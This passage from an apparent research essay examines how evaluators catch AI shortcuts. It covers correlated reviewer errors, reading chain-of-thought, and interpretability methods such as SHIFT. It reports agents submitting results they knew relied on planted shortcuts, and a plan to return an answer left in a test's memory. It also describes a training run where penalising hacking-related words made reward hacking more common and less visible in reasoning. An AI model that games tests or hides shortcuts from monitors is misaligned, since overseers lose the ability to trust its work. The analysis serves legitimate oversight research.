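The features were also easy to recognise as bad without medical training, since repeating "empower" clearly does not improve health advice. If the biased grade had instead favoured a particular drug, a reviewer might have noticed the drug appearing more and more often, but would have needed someone with medical knowledge to judge whether the advice was getting better or worse.

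People also recognised the features consistently once they had a definition. Five of the researchers independently rated how strongly a feature appeared in each of 120 answers, without knowing which stage of training each answer came from. All five gave the same rating for 85 answers, and at least four agreed on 101.

### Do models miss the same things?

Agreement between reviewers is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. BaitBench compared its two main reviewers with human judgements on 25 deliberately difficult cases, and each reviewer matched the human label in 19. The two agreed with each other in 23 cases, and their shared verdict matched the human label in 18 of those. They therefore made the same mistake in five cases, and each made only one mistake alone. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have been expected to share only one or two.

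Twenty-five cases are too few to establish a rate, and a case one reviewer finds difficult is likely to be difficult for another. Some of the human labels may also be wrong. Prasad and colleagues found no significant sign that the reviewers were more lenient towards agents from their own company, so favouritism does not obviously explain the overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports similar evidence from a much larger comparison of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

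Shared misses make a second reviewer less valuable than it seems. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20 out of 100 shortcuts. If their misses are independent, about four shortcuts will get past both. If they share five-sixths of their misses, as the two reviewers did in the difficult cases, about 17 will get past both, and the second reviewer will catch only about three that the first missed.

The usual reply is that a critic doesn't have to be reliable if a human can check what it points out. If a critic says that a folder with a similar name would defeat the "safedir" check, an engineer can confirm this in a minute, however many other mistakes the critic makes. The engineer can just as quickly confirm in a textbook that a chest drain is a treatment. When a textbook doesn't settle the matter, the engineer may still be able to run a test. For example, if a critic suggests that a model relies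 on chest drains, the engineer can paste drains into X-rays and see whether the model's answers change.

This addresses false criticisms well, but not the flaws that a critic fails to mention. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them, so that any knowledge the writer had of a mistake would also be available to the critic. But if the model lacked the knowledge to recognise a mistake, the human would receive no warning of it. People in the sandwiching experiments tended to treat finding no contradiction as evidence that an answer was right, and a critic's silence could easily have the same effect.

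## Reading the model's reasoning and internal features

A critic can warn a judge only about flaws it recognises, but the model that did the work may contain better evidence. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and engineers can record the internal steps any model uses to compute its answer. If a shortcut is visible in either place, evaluators may recognise it even if they can't judge the answer.

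### Plans to beat the test

A reader can understand a model's plan to exploit a test without knowing the subject being tested. Someone who had never programmed a graphics chip could not have told whether Sakana's supposed 150-fold speed-up was possible. But if a model had written the program and its reasoning had included a plan to return the answer left in the test program's memory instead of computing one, the same person would have known immediately that the result did not count.

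The agents in the BaitBench experiment often named the planted shortcut or questioned their own method in writing, but submitted the result anyway. A careful reader who knew little statistics could probably have caught many of these cases.

Reading the reasoning helps much less when the model doesn't present the step as a shortcut. When Aletheia used the wrong meaning of "convolution" in an Erdős problem, it presumably treated that meaning as obvious in its reasoning, and only a reader who knew the website's conventions would have objected. A model that reads X-rays might write that a visible chest drain supports a diagnosis of a collapsed lung, and an engineer could easily mistake that for sound medical reasoning. Reading the reasoning therefore exposes loopholes better than it exposes misreadings or spurious features.

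### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A developer who finds a model writing about cheating may be tempted to train it not to write such things. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures for this small run, which was not part of any production model. During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took silently, meaning that its reasoning did not mention them, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which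 suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

An evaluator who had only counted suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer, when they had probably become more common. Clean reasoning had also become weaker evidence that a solution contained no shortcut, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the model first takes shortcuts in 200 of 1,000 solutions. About 22 of these shortcuts don't show in the reasoning, so 822 solutions have clean reasoning, and one in 37 of those contains a shortcut. If the number of shortcuts then rises by 26% to 252, and about 92 don't show, 840 solutions have clean reasoning and one in nine of those contains a shortcut.

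When the training ended, the model was still mentioning nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, and an admission was still good evidence. But the absence of an admission became less informative. How much less depends on how the developer trained the model, which an outside evaluator usually doesn't know. Dragan and Popa give the training run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

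That policy may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments in toy settings where a penalty applied only to the final output also changed the reasoning. When a model was penalized for mentioning a certain form of cheating in its output, its reasoning stopped mentioning it too. The researchers suspect the same would happen in more realistic settings, but they describe their results as early.

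Models also differ in how much they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. An evaluator who relied on the model's reasoning then could not have known how cautiously to treat it.

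### Two classifiers with the same answers

The drain detector writes no reasoning, and neither do most medical classifiers that rely on shortcuts. An engineer has to look at such a model's internal computation to see how it reaches its answers.

There is a version of the problem in which nothing else can work. Suppose a hospital must choose between two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, that give the same answer to every case it has on file:

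C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in the available data

A hospital might have two diagnostic classifiers that get the same score on any test using the available data. One does the intended task and the other relies on a shortcut, so they will disagree about some future patients, but the hospital has no correct diagnoses for patients of that kind. Telling the two apart is called discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. Testing at a second hospital or searching through subgroups would help only by supplying correctly labelled cases on which the two disagree.

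The first COVID-19 dataset came close to this situation, because an image's source revealed the diagnosis. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) mentions this kind of dataset as one reason for studying the problem, and the training of language models on human approval as another. If people can judge only the easier examples, a model that does what they want and a model that does whatever they will approve of may earn the same reward. Marks and colleagues add that a signal is objectionable because nobody intended the model to use it, even if it predicts the label well.

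### Professors, nurses and 67 features

Marks and colleagues built a small example from professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses. A classifier could therefore get every answer right by recognising either profession or gender, and nobody could tell from the training set which it had used. The final test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

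The classifier was a simple final layer on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. On the balanced set it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to recognise women.

To find this out without the balanced set, Marks and colleagues needed units inside the model that a person could understand. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and single numbers in the list rarely have a meaning that anyone can name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

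x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + ... + b + ε

x is the list of numbers, each v is a pattern called a feature, and each f is that feature's strength in this text, usually zero. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε is the part of x that the dictionary doesn't capture. The dictionary had 64 times as many features as x had numbers.

Their method, SHIFT, then has four steps:

1. **Find the features that matter.** For each feature, estimate how much the classifier's error on the training biographies would change if the feature's strength were zero. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the right answer. If p is 0.9 normally and 0.3 without the feature, the error rises by log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the team used a faster approximation. It left 67 features.
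2. **Have a person label them.** For each feature, the team read the passages in a large general collection of text, The Pile, that activated it most strongly. They also looked at the words that the language model became more or less likely to produce when they switched the feature off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of these promoted words associated with women in biographies of women.
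3. **Switch off the irrelevant features.**
4. **Retrain the final layer, if necessary.** This uses the same biographies of male professors and female nurses as before.

They then tested each version on the balanced set. The first, second and last columns of the table are from Marks and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from those three.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses | Worst of the four groups |
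|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

The arithmetic works as follows. Let P be the score for profession, G the score for gender, A the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and D the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. For the first pair of groups, an answer that is right about profession also matches gender. For the second pair, it is right about one exactly when it is wrong about the other. Since the groups are equal in size,

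P = (A + D) / 2 and G = (A + 1 − D) / 2

so A = P + G − ½ and D = ½ + P − G.

Removing the shortcut therefore lowered the classifier's score from 99.3% to 92.5% on the kinds of people in its training set, but made it far better on everyone else. A developer with only that training set would have seen the score fall and might well have put the features back. The features were left out because a person judged that gender is not part of a profession.

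After retraining, the classifier matched the overall accuracy of one trained on the correct balanced labels, though its accuracy on its worst group was still about three points lower. It could not easily go back to using gender, because the features that carried most of that information had been turned off.

Human judgement also compared well with a method that had more information. Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to choose the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender, and switched those off instead. The overall score was the same as with human judgement, 88.5%, but the worst group scored only 62.9%. Single neurons, the model's original units, were much less useful. Hardly any had a recognisable meaning, so the team gave up trying to label them. Even when the team used the balanced set to choose which neurons to switch off, the score for profession reached only 75.5%.

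The result is weaker as evidence that SHIFT finds shortcuts nobody suspected. In principle the labeller doesn't have to know what the unwanted signal is, but the people who labelled these features had designed the experiment and knew it was gender. They had more help than even the forewarned participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. A fairer test would give the 67 features to somebody who knew only that the classifier was supposed to recognise professions. I expect that person would do almost as well here, because gender is a familiar source of bias.

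### Features that are missing from the dictionary

A person can label only the features that the dictionary contains. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the dictionaries left 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's internal numbers unexplained.

Rare ideas are the most likely to be missing. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites earlier work on a much larger dictionary, which had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for places such as coffee shops. That work suggested that a dictionary might need a billion features to capture an idea that appears once in a billion words or word fragments. This is a particular problem for specialist subjects, because a technical detail that matters a great deal to a radiologist may hardly ever appear in general text.

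Muhamed and colleagues therefore gave general dictionaries extra training on text from one subject. For the biographies, they used five examples to search The Pile for similar text and trained on what they found. They then repeated SHIFT with these specialised dictionaries. They also tried dictionaries cut to an eighth of their width, to see what would happen if many relevant features were missing.

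| Dictionary, before retraining the classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Specialised | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
| Cut to an eighth, then specialised | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% |

The third row is the most worrying for an evaluator. With too few features, SHIFT did not remove much of the classifier's reliance on gender, and retraining did not help. Someone who labelled every feature correctly would still have approved a classifier that misclassified more than half of one group, and nothing in the labels would have revealed the problem. Extra training on relevant text fixed most of it.

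The advantage of the full specialised dictionary is less certain than it appears in the table. Applying the formula above to its profession and gender scores gives an average of 86.8% for female professors and male nurses. If the four groups were equal in size, the worst group could not have scored above that average, yet its reported score is 88.5%. The scores for the general dictionary are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human labels, whereas Muhamed and colleagues say they chose features using the gender labels of the balanced set. Some of the difference between the dictionaries may therefore come from how the two teams chose features. After retraining, the difference nearly disappears, with worst-group scores of 89.0% and 89.5%.

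Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels to choose the features, so their experiment shows what a dictionary makes possible rather than what a person would notice. A labeller without gender labels has to rely on understanding the features.

### Labels in an unfamiliar field

Anyone can recognise a feature that responds to "she" and "her" and see that it shouldn't determine whether a classifier labels somebody a nurse. Judging features this way would be much harder for an engineer in medicine. A classifier that predicts a collapsed lung from doctors' notes might have separate features for chest drains, quiet breathing sounds on one side and air trapped under the skin. An engineer could read the passages that activate each feature and probably describe all three correctly, but would need to know that a chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung to decide which feature to switch off.

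The engineer also couldn't tell a shortcut from a real sign of disease by removing each feature in turn and measuring accuracy. On data where the shortcut always works, removing either one would lower accuracy. With the biographies, removing the shortcut lowered accuracy on the familiar cases by nearly seven points.

Specialised dictionaries make this difficulty more pressing. Muhamed and colleagues also trained a dictionary on physics-related text, starting from a small sample of physics papers. It represented more of the subject's rare words than one given extra training on general text, and many of these words were specific to physics. Such a dictionary would be more likely to contain the feature behind a shortcut in a physics model, but someone who knew no physics would find its features harder to judge. Collecting the text requires only some examples from the field, although they warn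 that unrepresentative examples could leave out relevant ideas.

Language models can write the labels, which saves a great deal of reading. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) read the ten passages that activated a feature most strongly and wrote an explanation. To test the explanation, the same model was given it along with ten passages and had to identify the five that activated the feature. The F1 score combines the share of its picks that were correct with the share of the five that it found. If the model picks four passages and three are correct, the shares are 0.75 and 0.6, and F1 is about 0.67.

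The dictionaries trained with extra physics text did not get better explanations than the one trained with extra general text, unless the team also gave more weight in training to the passages that a dictionary represented worst. With that change, the explanations predicted the features more accurately, apparently because the features were broader.

A high score means that the label correctly describes when the feature is active, not that the feature is relevant to the task. The label "mentions of a tube in the chest" might score a perfect 1, but the engineer still wouldn't know whether the tube was relevant, just as with the saliency map. A labelling model could also explain why the tube is there, but it would then be acting as a critic and have the same blind spots as other critics. Muhamed and colleagues allow for automatic judgements of relevance in their description of SHIFT but did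 not test them.

Feature labels help least when the model has learned more than any labeller knows. Suppose that one classifier predicts whether scientific statements are true, and another predicts whether well-informed people would believe them. The two agree wherever people can check the answer. A feature for "true" and a feature for "experts would accept this" would then be active on nearly the same passages, so reading those passages would not show which was which. Labelling a classifier's features would be as hard as working out which of the two classifiers it was. A medical feature that matches nothing in any textbook would raise a similar difficulty, since nobody could say whether it was a discovery or a fault in the scanner.

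Non-experts could still notice some shortcuts. If a classifier judged a statement's truth using a feature for how knowledgeable the asker seemed, anyone could see that something was wrong. The same goes for a system that is supposed to check whether a jewel is still in a vault but always relies on features about the security cameras. Internal features help non-experts most in cases like these, where the shortcut makes the model track something that plainly has no place in the task. A written plan to beat the test is easy to recognise for the same reason.

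One possible improvement is to study what a feature does in the model as well as which passages activate it. Marks and colleagues automatically mapped the connections between features for thousands of behaviours in Pythia-70M. In one group of examples, where the model continued a sequence, the map showed two kinds of feature at work, some that handled sequences in general and others that copied a number from an earlier repetition of the same pattern. A labeller who read only the examples could have missed this, because they seemed to share a single mechanism. How to check such maps is unresolved, and no one has tried them on a shortcut in a specialist field.

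### Where the labels come from

SHIFT is supposed to work without data on which the two classifiers disagree. One objection is that the method still depends on such data, though unlabelled, to interpret its features. The team labelled the features with passages from The Pile, a huge collection that must include many texts about female professors and male nurses, on which the classifiers would disagree. A labeller who sees a feature respond to women in all sorts of jobs can tell that it stands for gender.

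The reply is that these examples are convenient but not essential. Someone who saw only biographies of male professors and female nurses would still notice that a feature responded to "she" and "her" but not to words such as "hospital". They could not strictly rule out that the feature responded to "she" only when it referred to a nurse, but this would be a strange thing for a model to represent. The reply includes the caveat that such alternatives could be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour.

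This seems right about pronouns, but nobody has repeated the experiment with labels from the biographies alone. It also doesn't account for the dictionary, which the team had also trained on The Pile. An autoencoder trained only on the biographies would have been less likely to learn separate features for being a woman and being a nurse, because the two always occurred together. It might have learned one feature for both, and switching that off would have removed both the shortcut and the intended signal.

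The objection weakens the practical case for SHIFT less. Unlabelled text is easy to get, and an engineer can collect it without knowing the subject. The method doesn't need correct answers to the cases on which the classifiers disagree, which are hard to get in medicine. But the text must contain the relevant ideas separately. General text mentions plenty of women who are not nurses. For a new disease that every hospital treats in the same way, there may be hardly any descriptions of the disease without the treatment, so a dictionary could merge the two just when an evaluator most needs to tell them apart.
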